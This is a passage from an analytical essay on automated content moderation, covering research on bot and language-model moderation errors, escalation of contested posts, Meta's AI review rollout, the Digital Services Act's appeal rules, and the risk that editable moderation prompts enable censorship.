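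The paper reports that 46% of the actions in disputed cases belonged to cases that involved a bot, and that 87% of disputed cases began with a bot and ended with a human. For both figures to be true, disputes among humans alone would have to average more than 27 actions each, so at least one figure is probably wrong or counts something else.

When a bot acted first in a disputed case, it had removed the comment 95% of the time. In 93% of the disputed cases that went from bot to human, a human approved the comment directly after the bot had removed it. These percentages cover only disputed cases and leave out wrongful removals that nobody noticed, so they don't show how often bots make mistakes overall.

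Many of these reversals corrected filtering errors and had little to do with values. One bot removed a comment containing the word "entrenched" because its filter for transgender topics searched for "tren". Another removed a joke by a self-described "europoor" under a filter for racism. Better filters would have avoided these disputes.

Other disputes did require judgment. Among cases with a logged reason, trolling made up almost 10% of disputed cases and 5% of undisputed ones. Disputes were also relatively common over harassment and brigading, in which members of one community go to another to disrupt it. Rules about formatting rarely caused disputes.

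Alipour and colleagues discarded all data from after 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the bots in the study are mostly simple filters, and today's language models would make different mistakes. The communities had chosen to publish their logs, and most of them discuss politics or other controversial subjects. This makes them useful for finding disputes, but not for estimating how common disputes are elsewhere.

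### Language models on the same cases

Alipour and colleagues then gave 24,000 of the cases to six language models: Llama 8B and 70B, Qwen 7B and 32B, Gemini Flash and GPT-5 Mini. Each model received the comment and the community's name, description and rules, and had to approve or remove the comment. The researchers treated the last action in the log as correct and measured performance with macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for approvals and removals. Random guessing would score about 0.5 on a sample with equal numbers of each.

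| Type of case | Llama 70B | Range across six models |
|---|---|---|
| Undisputed, humans only | 0.61 | 0.58–0.61 |
| Disputed, bot involved | 0.59 | 0.56–0.60 |
| Disputed, humans only | 0.51 | 0.39–0.52 |
| Undisputed, bot involved | 0.51 | 0.38–0.51 |

The models did much worse on disputes between humans than on cases humans had handled without dispute. But they did about as badly on undisputed cases involving a bot. Disputes involving a bot, where a human had usually overruled it, were little harder for them. Whether a case was disputed is therefore a poor guide to how hard it was for a model. Even the best score, 0.61, is not far above guessing, perhaps because the models didn't see the conversation around the comment.

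The published abstract of Alipour and colleagues concludes, "Focusing on improving these models is unpromising." The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds, because it shows only what one kind of model can learn from the text. To measure how hard the cases were, the researchers trained RoBERTa, an older language model, on the comments alone and checked how much the text helped it predict the final action. A stronger model that also had the thread and the moderators' past decisions might do better. In disputes between human moderators, however, even a better model would be counted as wrong whenever it agreed with the moderator who was overruled.

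The test also leaves open whether a model could have recognised these cases as disputed, which is what escalation needs.

### Confidence as a sign of disagreement

Yadav tested this with a cheap commercial model, which the paper calls System One, that answers yes-or-no questions with probabilities. The test used 142,658 comments from CivilComments, with extra comments from the range where raters disagreed. Yadav treated a comment as more uncertain the closer its probability was to 0.5, then checked whether this measure identified the quarter of comments on which raters were most divided.

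System One did not recognise the comments on which raters disagreed. Its ROC AUC was 0.46, where 0.5 is guessing, and the correlation between its uncertainty and rater disagreement was −0.04. Yadav warns that a system can be confident where people disagree and uncertain where they agree. This happened on some comments, but across the whole dataset uncertainty and disagreement were unrelated, partly because System One is overconfident. In a random sample of comments, when it gave a 97% probability of toxicity, an average of only 49% of raters agreed.

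Yadav also asked the model six more specific questions about each comment: whether it was an insult, a threat, obscene, sexually explicit, severely toxic or an attack on someone's identity. Comments that were borderline on several of these questions often divided raters, and the ROC AUC rose to 0.75. But the questions came from the dataset's own labels, and the same method scored only 0.52 on 7,599 comments from a hate-speech dataset. A forum would therefore have to find questions that match its members' disagreements.

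Models trained on many people's votes can detect disagreement better without extra questions. On 435 comments that several systems scored, Perspective's ordinary confidence detected disagreement with a ROC AUC of 0.75. But Perspective was trained on this dataset, so the test doesn't show how well it would do on a new forum.

*Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (Bisharat, Skees and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem on Instagram. Five annotators had rated the severity of 9,553 bullying comments as mild, moderate or severe, and all five agreed on only 4.1% of them. About three quarters of the comments were contested, meaning that fewer than four annotators agreed on a rating. A model's uncertainty distinguished contested comments from the rest only slightly better than chance (ROC AUC 0.54).

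The model's error rate was 1.9 times as high on contested comments as on clear ones, although it could not predict which comments were contested. Part of this difference is automatic, because a majority label based on three votes out of five could easily have gone the other way.

Adjusting the model's probabilities after training brought its predicted split between mild, moderate and severe much closer, on average, to the annotators' actual split. But its uncertainty was still no better than chance at identifying the comments on which annotators disagreed.

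### Comparing the reasons of several agents

In *Knowing When to Escalate*, Wawer and Chudziak (2026) look for disagreement among several language-model agents instead of relying on one model's confidence. They created five agents from the same model, GPT-5.4-Nano, by instructing each to focus on a different concern: harm, context, community norms, free expression or the law. Each agent wrote its reasons and voted to keep or remove the post.

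A second program turned each agent's reasons into a list of numbers and measured how similar the five texts were on average. The system then sorted posts by whether the reasons were similar and whether at least four agents agreed on the verdict. Wawer and Chudziak were most interested in posts where the agents gave similar reasons but different verdicts. They suggest that such agents understand the post the same way but weigh its features differently, as people with different values might.

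The test used 1,000 posts from a hate-speech dataset and measured human disagreement by the spread of annotators' ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Agents' reasons | Agents' verdicts | Posts | Average human disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | Divided | 127 | 0.81 |
| Different | Divided | 635 | 0.73 |
| Similar | Agreed | 41 | 0.59 |
| Different | Agreed | 197 | 0.34 |

People did disagree most about the posts in the top row. Combining reasons and verdicts gave a ROC AUC of 0.72 for identifying the quarter of posts with the most human disagreement, compared with 0.68 for the reasons alone and 0.66 for the split in votes. The combination's F1 score was 0.59, compared with 0.51 for the reasons alone. If precision and recall were equal, a system with an F1 of 0.59 would escalate 250 of the 1,000 posts, catching about 148 of the 250 most disputed and missing the other 102.

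The method gained nothing when all five agents had the same instructions, so the different perspectives mattered. Two other base models gave similar results.

The table also gives reason to doubt the explanation. Wawer and Chudziak consider posts good candidates for automation when the agents reach the same verdict for similar reasons. People disagreed more about those posts than about the ones for which the agents reached the same verdict for different reasons, though the group contains only 41 posts. The agents were also divided on 762 of the 1,000 posts, so escalating every split vote would leave the software only 238 to decide.

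Wawer and Chudziak acknowledge that a language model's stated reasons may not be what produced its verdict. The method also can't show why people disagree. In one example, a post complained that "these people" were destroying what "we" had built. The agents split between preventing harm and protecting political speech, and human moderators might split the same way. But the post doesn't identify "these people", and a moderator who could read the thread might find the case easy.

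### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a model's score into a set of plausible labels. Suppose the forum checks the probability its classifier gave to the correct label for each of nine posts with known labels, and the lowest is 0.25. For each new post, the forum then keeps every label to which the classifier gives a probability of at least 0.25.

If the classifier gives a new post a 0.9 probability of being a violation, "harmless" gets only 0.1. The set then contains only "violation", and the software acts on that label. The Harbour Party post scored 0.7, which leaves 0.3 for "harmless". Both labels stay in the set, so the software sends the post to a person.

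With nine posts whose correct labels are known, the set for a new post will contain its correct label at least 90% of the time, provided the new post comes from the same source as the other nine. In that case, the new post is equally likely to take any place when all ten are ranked by the probability given to the correct label. The set omits the correct label only when the new post ranks last, which happens at most one time in ten. Larger samples work the same way but give a more stable cut-off.

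Villate-Castillo and colleagues used this rule on CivilComments, keeping only comments with at least ten annotators. They set the guarantee at 90% and escalated every comment whose set contained both "toxic" and "not toxic". The model had been wrong about roughly 41% of the escalated comments, so reviewers would have spent more than half their time on comments it had classified correctly. The rule could also detect at most about 45% of the comments that divided annotators.

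They therefore trained the model to predict disagreement as well. If *a* is the share of annotators who called a comment toxic, disagreement is

d = 1 − 2 × |a − 0.5|.

A comment's disagreement score is 0 if the vote is unanimous, 0.8 if it is six to four, and 1 if it is evenly split. Moderators choose a threshold, and comments that score above it go to a person, even if the model is sure of the majority's verdict. This separates disagreement among people from the model's uncertainty, two reasons for escalation that a single confidence score combines.

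The 90% guarantee covers the gold label and not people's opinions, so it doesn't raise the limit on how many opinions a single label can match. *Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity* (2026) says the guarantee may fail when the label is ambiguous, and describes a variant that sets the cut-off using several plausible labels for each example.

*The Ghost Annotator* (Lai, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) uses the scoring part of conformal prediction to compare models with individual annotators. The score is higher when the model gives little probability to the annotator's label, and higher still when it puts the rest on a single other label. For example, suppose an annotator labels a post "fine", and the other options are "rude" and "hateful". The score is 0.57 if the model gives "hateful" a probability of 0.9 and the other two labels 0.05 each, and about 0.22 if it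 gives all three about the same probability.

Lai and colleagues tested four small Llama and Qwen models on four datasets of tweets and online comments. The models were generally more uncertain when annotators disagreed more, though the strength of this relationship varied between datasets. They also examined "ghost predictions", labels that a model assigned but no annotator did. The larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, were more confident in these predictions than the models with 1 and 1.5 billion. A system that escalated only the posts its model was uncertain about would therefore tend to miss the larger models' ghost predictions.

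The number of ghost predictions a model makes depends partly on how many people labelled each post. One dataset had about 32 annotators per post, who used 92% of the available labels, so a model choosing at random would make a ghost prediction only 8% of the time. Another had about six annotators per post, who used 35% of the labels, so the same model would make a ghost prediction 65% of the time. A larger group of annotators might have chosen some of the unused labels.

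### Which posts are worth a reviewer's time?

Which posts are best to escalate depends on what the forum's reviewers are meant to do. Yadav shows this by adding a penalty for human review to the penalties for missed violations and wrongful removals. In the main example, a missed violation has a penalty of 5 units, a wrongful removal 1 and a human review 0.5. Under the threshold formula, a post should then be removed when the probability of a violation is above 1/6. Yadav uses the share of raters who call a comment toxic as that probability.

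| Share who object | Cheaper automatic action | Expected cost | Saved by human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Leave up | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| 17% | Either | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| 50% | Remove | 0.50 | 0 |
| 60% | Remove | 0.40 | −0.10 |

With these costs, review saves the most on posts that about one person in six objects to. It saves nothing on posts that divide people evenly, because removing them automatically costs no more than asking a reviewer. A forum that follows this rule therefore automates many of its most contested decisions.

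The calculation treats disagreement among the public as uncertainty about a fact. But if half of the members think a post should stay up, that doesn't mean removing it has a 50% chance of being wrong. Yadav acknowledges this and describes escalation as a shift of authority that may not recover any objective truth. If the forum values having a person decide contested cases, it should include that value in the calculation, and the evenly divided posts may then be worth reviewing.

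Bisharat and colleagues reached a similar result for accuracy. They simulated sending 30% of comments to people and measured how often the model matched the majority label on the rest. Choosing comments by the model's confidence gave 77.0%, and adding perfect knowledge of which comments had divided the annotators gave 77.2%, a difference that could be chance. They recommend escalating comments by confidence and showing reviewers the predicted split of opinion. Nobody has tested whether seeing the split improves reviewers' decisions, and it might push reviewers towards the predicted majority.

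### When reviewers are few or disagree

Suppose the forum's software escalates 300 posts a day, and its three volunteers can each review 40. The other 180 have to wait, or the software has to decide them after all. A post that stays hidden while it waits may miss the discussion it was written for, and a threat that stays visible may reach its target. The forum therefore has to choose a default, which determines the outcome of most contested cases. The shortage gets worse when platforms cut their review staff.

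Adding reviewers would not make moderators agree. If 60% of moderators would remove a post, two chosen at random will disagree 48% of the time. Two panels of five, each deciding by majority, would still disagree 43% of the time, and each panel takes five times as much work as a single moderator. In the Instagram data, a single annotator's macro-F1 against the majority of the other four was only 0.53, while the best models scored about 0.70 against the majority of all five. These scores are not strictly comparable, and the annotators were crowd workers with no community to moderate. Still, if the aim were only to reproduce the majority label, sending a comment to one such person could make the result worse.

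Human reviewers can also do things that the model can't, such as ask a post's author what they meant, read up on a local quarrel, notice that the rule needs an exception, or discuss the case with one another. Escalation is most useful when reviewers have the time and authority to do these things.

In 11,587 pairs of opposing decisions by human moderators on Reddit, the moderator who reversed a decision had on average served 51 days longer than the one who made it. Alipour and colleagues attribute this to the greater competence of longer-serving moderators, but rank would explain it equally well, since newer moderators may hesitate to overrule senior ones.

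### How a review becomes the next gold label

A reviewer's decision usually looks like any other label. Alipour and colleagues treated the last action as correct because it persisted, and a forum that retrains its classifier on its own logs would do the same.

What the next classifier learns depends on who reviewed the posts. Suppose ten posts like the one about the Harbour Party come in, and 60% of moderators would remove each of them. If a different moderator decides each case, the posts will get about six "violation" labels and four "harmless" ones. A well-calibrated classifier can learn from this split that people disagree about such posts. Bisharat and colleagues found some support for this idea, since their adjustment worked as well with one annotator's label per comment as with all five.

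If the same senior moderator decides all ten posts, he or she may label every one a "violation". The next classifier might then give such posts a score of 0.95 and stop escalating them. Four in ten moderators would still disagree, but they would no longer see the posts. Recording only the majority verdict of a large panel has a similar effect. The forum can avoid this by keeping each reviewer's vote and reasons, and marking labels from disputed cases.

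With escalation, moderators also add new labels only to posts that the software has flagged, so they may never see a mistake it made with high confidence. To find these mistakes, the forum could pick some automatic decisions at random each week and give each one to two moderators who don't know what the software decided. If both moderators would reject the software's decision, it is probably an error. If they disagree with each other, the post is contested even though the software treated it as clear.

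## Who should choose the values, and how can decisions be challenged?

When two moderators independently reject one of the software's decisions, the software has probably misapplied the forum's rule. But their agreement doesn't show whether the rule is good or whether the right people wrote it.

A moderation system is accurate if it applies its standard correctly, and legitimate if the standard is right and was chosen in a way that the people subject to it have reason to accept. A system can have either quality without the other. If the town forum's owner belongs to the party in power and bans criticism of the council, a classifier that enforces the ban without error is accurate, but the ban is not legitimate. If the members instead agree on a rule against threats after an open debate, and the classifier misses half of the threats, the rule is legitimate but the system is inaccurate. Better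 software would help the members enforce their rule, but it would make the owner's ban more harmful, because a classifier that catches 95% of critical posts instead of 50% removes nearly twice as many of them.

### Fewer mistakes, by whose count?

In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that over the next few years it would use more advanced AI to enforce its rules on Facebook and Instagram and rely less on outside contractors. It promised to deploy these systems only once they consistently did better than its current methods. In early tests, they found twice as much banned sexual solicitation as review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. Meta also said the systems worked in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas it had previously covered about 80 languages. People would still play a key role in the riskiest decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts and reports to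 the police. Meta's published rules, the Community Standards, would stay the same.

By June, AI was doing half of Meta's content review, according to Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*. Meta wanted to raise the share to more than 90% for certain formats by the end of the year, according to The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report. (The 90% refers to the amount of work, not to staff, despite Hutchinson's title.)

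*Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) summarises what Meta employees told the Guardian in November. They said Meta's AI moderation systems had trouble with nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and often removed posts that should have stayed up. Users found it harder than before to get such errors corrected. Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average and found 10% more actual violations.

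Meta and its employees could both be right, because an average can hide a decline in some languages. Here is an invented example in which human reviewers get one post in ten wrong:

| Language | Posts | Human mistakes | AI mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 90,000 | 9,000 | 7,200 |
| Other languages | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| All | 100,000 | 10,000 | 8,700 |

The AI makes 13% fewer mistakes overall but 50% more in languages other than English.

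Neither side's evidence is strong. The employees are anonymous and may mostly see cases that went wrong. Meta's statement omits the languages, the number of posts and the human error rate, so errors could have fallen from 10% to 8.7% or from 1% to 0.87%. If the 13% is a reduction in the error rate, the total number of mistakes would rise once the systems made about 15% more decisions than people had. In Meta's favour, the systems reportedly made fewer mistakes while finding more violations. Moving a threshold usually improves one of these and worsens the other, so if both figures come from the same test, the systems probably distinguished violations from harmless posts better than the reviewers did, at least by Meta's count.

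To count mistakes, somebody has to decide the right answer for each post, and Meta didn't say in its statement who did. Meta's own experts probably did, applying the company's rules, since its researchers used experts' labels in the training experiments by Liu and colleagues. A "mistake" would then be a decision that differed from the experts' reading of the policy. A reviewer in Nairobi who recognised a local joke could be marked wrong if the expert had missed it.

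On contested posts, a model could appear to outperform human reviewers without understanding the posts any better. Suppose 30 of every 100 human "mistakes" are on posts where the reviewer and the experts read the rule differently, and both readings are reasonable. A model that learned the experts' reading well enough to agree with them on half of these posts would make 15 fewer "mistakes", which is more than the whole improvement Meta reported. This would benefit a company that wants consistent enforcement, but it wouldn't show that the experts' reading is right. The same model would score just as well on a worse rule.

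Someone outside the company could check these figures. The Oversight Board, a group of outside experts that Meta created to review its moderation decisions, announced such an inquiry on 1 October in *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026). The Board had welcomed Meta's March plan for its possible benefits, including fewer wrongful removals, better explanations and less distressing work for reviewers. It also warned that language models struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language, and called for independent oversight and published data.

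In its inquiry, the Board asks how language models compare with older classifiers and human reviewers, when they should pass a case to a person, how they perform in languages with little training data, and how outsiders should test them. The Board plans to publish guidance for all companies and has had early access to Meta's new system. Because that access is confidential, the public may not be able to check what the Board saw. Its questions are mostly about applying rules well, but it will judge the systems by human rights standards as well as Meta's own policies. It could therefore call a decision wrong even if Meta's experts had labelled it correct.

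### Five possible choosers

At present, a company usually chooses the values. Meta writes the Community Standards and decides which of them to enforce most actively. In 2025, it concentrated its own searches on illegal content and the most severe violations. The best argument for this arrangement is that the company knows what its systems can enforce, can change a rule for every country within hours, and is responsible for the service. But its interests differ from its users' interests, as Facebook's test of downranking "bad for the world" posts showed. Its mistakes may also affect people who have little influence over it. APC's *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* notes that Meta's job cuts in May 2026 included staff who work on hate speech and disinformation, and argues that the absence of such teams can threaten public safety in the Global South.

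A state has a better claim to set rules for everyone, at least if voters can remove the government and courts can overrule it. In a policy brief, Cowls, Darius and colleagues argue that states should regulate moderation systems more actively. Regulators lack the information to judge how these systems affect free expression, and users lack effective ways to challenge them. The danger is that a government will use its power to silence opponents. The EU's Digital Services Act offers some protection. In the final text from the Council of the European Union (2022), an authority that orders a platform to act against a post must name the law the post breaks and explain why. The Act also rules out any general obligation on platforms to monitor what users post. States decide what is illegal, and platforms can add their own rules.

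Members of a community know its jokes and quarrels, and they have to live with its rules. On Reddit, volunteer moderators apply rules written for their own community, and a language model could apply such rules if the community put them in a prompt. But a community can be unfair to a minority of its members. If Harbour Party voters are a fifth of the town forum's members, the other four fifths can outvote them every time and allow attacks on them. People outside the community have no vote, even when its members organise harassment against them.

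Users could also choose the values themselves. The browser extension that Kolluri and colleagues built for X lets people weight the values in their own feeds, which accommodates differences that no common rule could. But a councillor can't use it to keep their address out of other people's feeds.

A representative public body would be a panel of ordinary people, perhaps chosen by lottery, who hear evidence and arguments before recommending a rule. Nobody could buy a seat or campaign for one, and members would have time to think about a question that most voters never consider. Small groups would still have little power. A group that makes up 6% of the population would have no member on about 54% of randomly drawn juries of ten (0.94¹⁰). A panel of 1,000 would include about 60 of them, enough to be heard but not to win a vote. Representative annotator pools have the same weakness. The Oversight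 Board is only a partial example. It operates outside Meta's management and reviews the company's policies as well as single decisions, but its members are experts who were not chosen by public vote or lottery.

These arrangements can coexist, because each suits different decisions. National law can determine when "Run them out of town" is a criminal threat. The forum's members can decide whether to allow "parasites", as long as the rule protects every party's voters equally. Each member can choose how much politics to see. The company that supplies the software then only has to apply these standards and report how well it does so. A public body would be most useful for decisions in which the company has a financial interest, such as how much engagement to give up for a calmer feed. People will still disagree about which category a post belongs to, so they also need ways to challenge decisions.

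### What an appeal can change

Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Contestability For Content Moderation*, describe how Facebook suspended Lance Brown Eyes's account under a policy that required real names. The company's software had systematically suspended Native Americans with names like his. Facebook let him change his name back, and many others appealed too, but each successful appeal corrected only one decision. The software stayed the same until the community went to the press.

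An appeal is easier to win when the user knows the reason for the decision. Under Article 17 of the Digital Services Act, a service that removes or downranks a post because it is illegal or breaks the service's rules must tell the author why. If a large platform removed the Harbour Party post, it would have to state the rule, the facts it relied on, why the post broke the rule, whether software had found the post or made the decision, and how to challenge the decision.

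Article 17 requires platforms to explain why they downranked a post only if it was for breaking a rule or law. A societal objective function might drop a post 200 places because a model gave it a high score for partisan animosity, even if the post broke neither. Its author would then have no right to an explanation under the article.

Authors have at least six months to complain to the platform for free. People who reported a post can also complain if the platform left it up. The platform can't leave decisions on complaints to software alone, and qualified staff must supervise them. After that, a user can go to a certified independent body, usually at little or no cost. That body normally has 90 days to decide, but it can't force the platform to accept its decision. A court can still hear the case. The Council of the European Union's text exempts small companies from the complaint and settlement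 duties unless their platform is very large. A small firm that ran the town forum would therefore have to give members reasons for its decisions, but wouldn't have to offer a formal appeal.

In *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (York and McSherry, 2026), EFF calls for human moderators to decide appeals promptly and for users to have a chance to explain the context. The Act's wording is weaker, since a staff member who approves a model's recommendation every ten seconds might arguably count as supervising it. EFF says that automation should help moderators, not replace them, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to automate 90% of review. It also recommends that companies disclose when they use automation, publish assessments of its effects on human rights, and audit their systems and vendors for bias, especially in neglected languages and conflict zones.

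An earlier figure from Meta supports the concern about languages. According to leaked documents cited by York and McSherry, the company's software for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic posts "77 percent of the time". This presumably means 77% of the deletions were wrong, not that Meta deleted 77% of all nonviolent Arabic posts. The figure is several years old, so it doesn't show how well Meta's new systems handle Arabic.

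Article 15 requires all but small platforms to report, at least once a year, how many complaints they received, how many decisions they reversed, and the indicators of accuracy and error that Wei and colleagues find too vague. Reversals are a poor measure of error because most people never complain. Suppose a platform removes 10,000 posts, 1,000 of them wrongly, and one in ten of the wronged users complains. Even if the platform reverses all 100 of those removals, it will report reversing 1% of removals, when 10% were wrong.

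Reversals can't reveal a bad rule either. If the forum's owner bans criticism of the council, a reviewer who applies the ban faithfully will reject every complaint, and the reversal rate will be zero. Article 14 of the Act partly addresses this problem by requiring services to enforce their rules with due regard for freedom of expression and other fundamental rights, so a user could argue that a removal was wrong even though it followed the rule.

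### What users asked for

Vaccaro and colleagues ran nine online workshops with 33 people in June 2020 to find out how users would want to challenge moderation decisions. Each workshop drew participants from one of three groups that moderation had often harmed: people of colour, LGBTQ+ people and artists. Participants discussed a real case and then designed something that would help. In one case, a mother wrote on Facebook about a stranger who had shouted racist abuse at her two young sons. She quoted his words, and Facebook deleted the post within 20 minutes. An appeal could have corrected the mistake if Facebook's rule allowed people to quote abuse in order to report it; otherwise, she would have needed a way to challenge the rule.

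The participants wanted moderation to be both accurate and legitimate. When asked which values mattered most for judging a moderation system, 20 named values related to inclusivity (such as tolerance or diversity), 19 named values related to competence (such as consistency or accuracy), and 14 mentioned communication.

Many of the participants' designs gave users a part in moderation decisions. One participant suggested asking ten or even a thousand randomly chosen users whether Facebook should allow a post. Others wanted elected boards that would set standards and hear disputes. Some preferred an exchange of evidence, in which an artist could show that others valued her work and the platform could show whom the work had hurt. One participant thought such an exchange might be fairer than a vote, because the community can be wrong and a good argument can show why. Participants also wanted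 to speak to a person who would acknowledge that losing a post or an account had upset them.

Participants recognised problems with their own proposals. Majorities could overrule the groups the juries were meant to protect, and people with extreme views might be the most eager to volunteer. Jurors would have to look at disturbing material without the support that paid moderators ought to get. Participants also disagreed about whether someone from outside a group could learn enough to judge its posts.

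The workshops were small, the participants were volunteers, and the cases probably steered them towards inclusivity. Nobody built or tested the designs, so the study is evidence of what some affected users want, but not of whether the designs would work. It suggests that a faster appeals form would meet only part of the demand, since many participants also wanted a say in the standard.

### Contesting algorithms, step by step

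Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, argue that people need ways to collectively contest decisions that go against the public interest. Courts already allow some of this in speech law, because judges give reasons that others can criticise and later courts can depart from. But courts are too slow to examine millions of removals. Elkin-Koren and Perel, in *Speech Contestation by Design*, therefore propose building disagreement into the software.

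Their example of what goes wrong now involves an Instagram account that reports century-old news as if it were happening today. In July 2021, it announced, with a photograph, that Adolf Hitler had become leader of the Nazi party. Instagram removed the post automatically and rejected the author's appeal, citing "violence or dangerous organizations". A court would have had to weigh the post's educational purpose against the risk of glorifying Hitler, and the public could have argued about the result, which Instagram's process did not allow.

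Elkin-Koren and Perel suggest adding a second system, which they call a contesting algorithm. It would work like this:

1. The platform's software selects a post for removal.
2. Before the post comes down, an independent system scores it against a declared set of public values. Civil-society groups or courts, for example, would supply the standards.
3. If the independent system agrees, the platform removes the post.
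4. If it disagrees, the post stays up until a person settles the conflict, or a program does so by comparing the two scores.
5. Both systems learn from the result.

Suppose the forum's software gives the Harbour Party post a score of 0.8, above its threshold of 0.75. A civil-liberties group's system, built on court decisions about threats, gives it 0.3. The post stays up while a moderator compares the reasons on each side. The log of such conflicts may be more useful than any single result. If the two systems' results conflict for 2% of spam removals but 40% of removals for insulting politicians, members can see that the forum protects politicians more than the courts do, which they couldn't learn from an annual count of removals.

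The proposal leaves several problems unsolved. It checks only posts that the platform wants to remove, so it does not help the target of a threat that the platform's software missed. It also keeps a real threat online during a dispute. If a large platform selects a million posts a day for removal, disagreement on 1% would create 10,000 cases a day for people to review. Letting a program settle these cases would avoid the backlog but remove the deliberation the system was meant to create.

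The final step could also weaken the system over time. Two models that learn from the same results will tend to adopt the same standard. Their decisions would then differ less often, even if the public remained as divided. The independent system would probably have to limit its use of these results, for instance by learning only from its own sponsors' judgments. Somebody still has to choose those sponsors. Elkin-Koren and Perel allow for several public systems with different values, and argue that people who can't agree on a standard may still agree on a fair procedure for disputing it.

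Elkin-Koren and Perel's other proposal, separation of functions, would have external, independent algorithms remove illegal content and leave the platform to apply its own rules. Platforms now use much of the same technology to target advertisements, personalise feeds and enforce speech rules, so commercial aims can influence enforcement. For the Harbour Party post, an external system would decide whether "Run them out of town" was an unlawful threat, while the forum would decide whether "parasites" was too rude. This would make it clearer who was responsible for each decision, but it would also give whoever controlled the external system the power to remove posts.

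### A ready means of censorship

Any method that lets a forum apply good values works equally well for bad ones. A mayor who wanted the town forum to hide criticism of the council would once have had to persuade three volunteer moderators, any of whom might refuse or tell the local newspaper. If a language model applies the rules, the mayor would need to persuade only the person who edits the prompt. Adding one sentence, such as "Posts that undermine confidence in the council are harmful", would affect every later post. A score for a social value can be abused in the same way, since Piccardi and colleagues used one score both to warm and to cool people's feelings towards the other political party.

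A 2025 joint declaration by free-expression officials from the United Nations and three regional organisations, quoted by York and McSherry, warns that AI moderation "can lead to over-removal, discrimination and censorship". EFF asks lawmakers not to require automated moderation, and not to dictate platforms' designs in order to favour or disfavour particular expression.

Unstated values also permit censorship and are harder to contest. A government could press a company to relabel its training data without any change to the written policy. Elkin-Koren and Perel point out that outsiders can then only infer the standard from scattered cases and bulk statistics. They describe how YouTube's copyright filter flagged a video in which law professors explained how to judge whether two songs are too similar. The filter measured how much of the songs the video contained, although the law allows some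 educational uses. A numerical cut-off that the public couldn't see had replaced the legal standard. Platforms have often made this worse by refusing to explain their systems or making misleading statements about them, according to Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation*.

Stating values explicitly makes a moderation standard easier to change, but it makes the change easier to notice only if the public can read the stated values. A prompt that a company keeps secret is therefore the worst arrangement, because a censor can easily rewrite the rules while critics have no text to point to.

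Existing law only partly prevents platforms from changing their moderation standards without telling users. The Digital Services Act requires services to publish their rules, describe the tools that enforce them, including algorithms, and tell users about significant changes to their terms. But a forum could keep its published ban on "demeaning" posts and change only the definition in its moderation model's prompt, and it's unclear whether that would count as a change to the terms. Publishing the record of prompt edits that Palla and colleagues propose would let users see such changes.

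The risk of censorship also differs between the two designs that Elkin-Koren and Perel propose. A contesting algorithm can delay a removal but can't start one, so a government that captured it could at most keep some posts online. An external system built to remove illegal content would be much more useful to a censor. Countries with weak courts should be especially wary of it.

The reply to the censorship objection is also weaker in countries where critics risk prison, because it depends on people being able to read a published rule and object to it safely. In those countries, publishing the rule may do little more than tell people what not to say.
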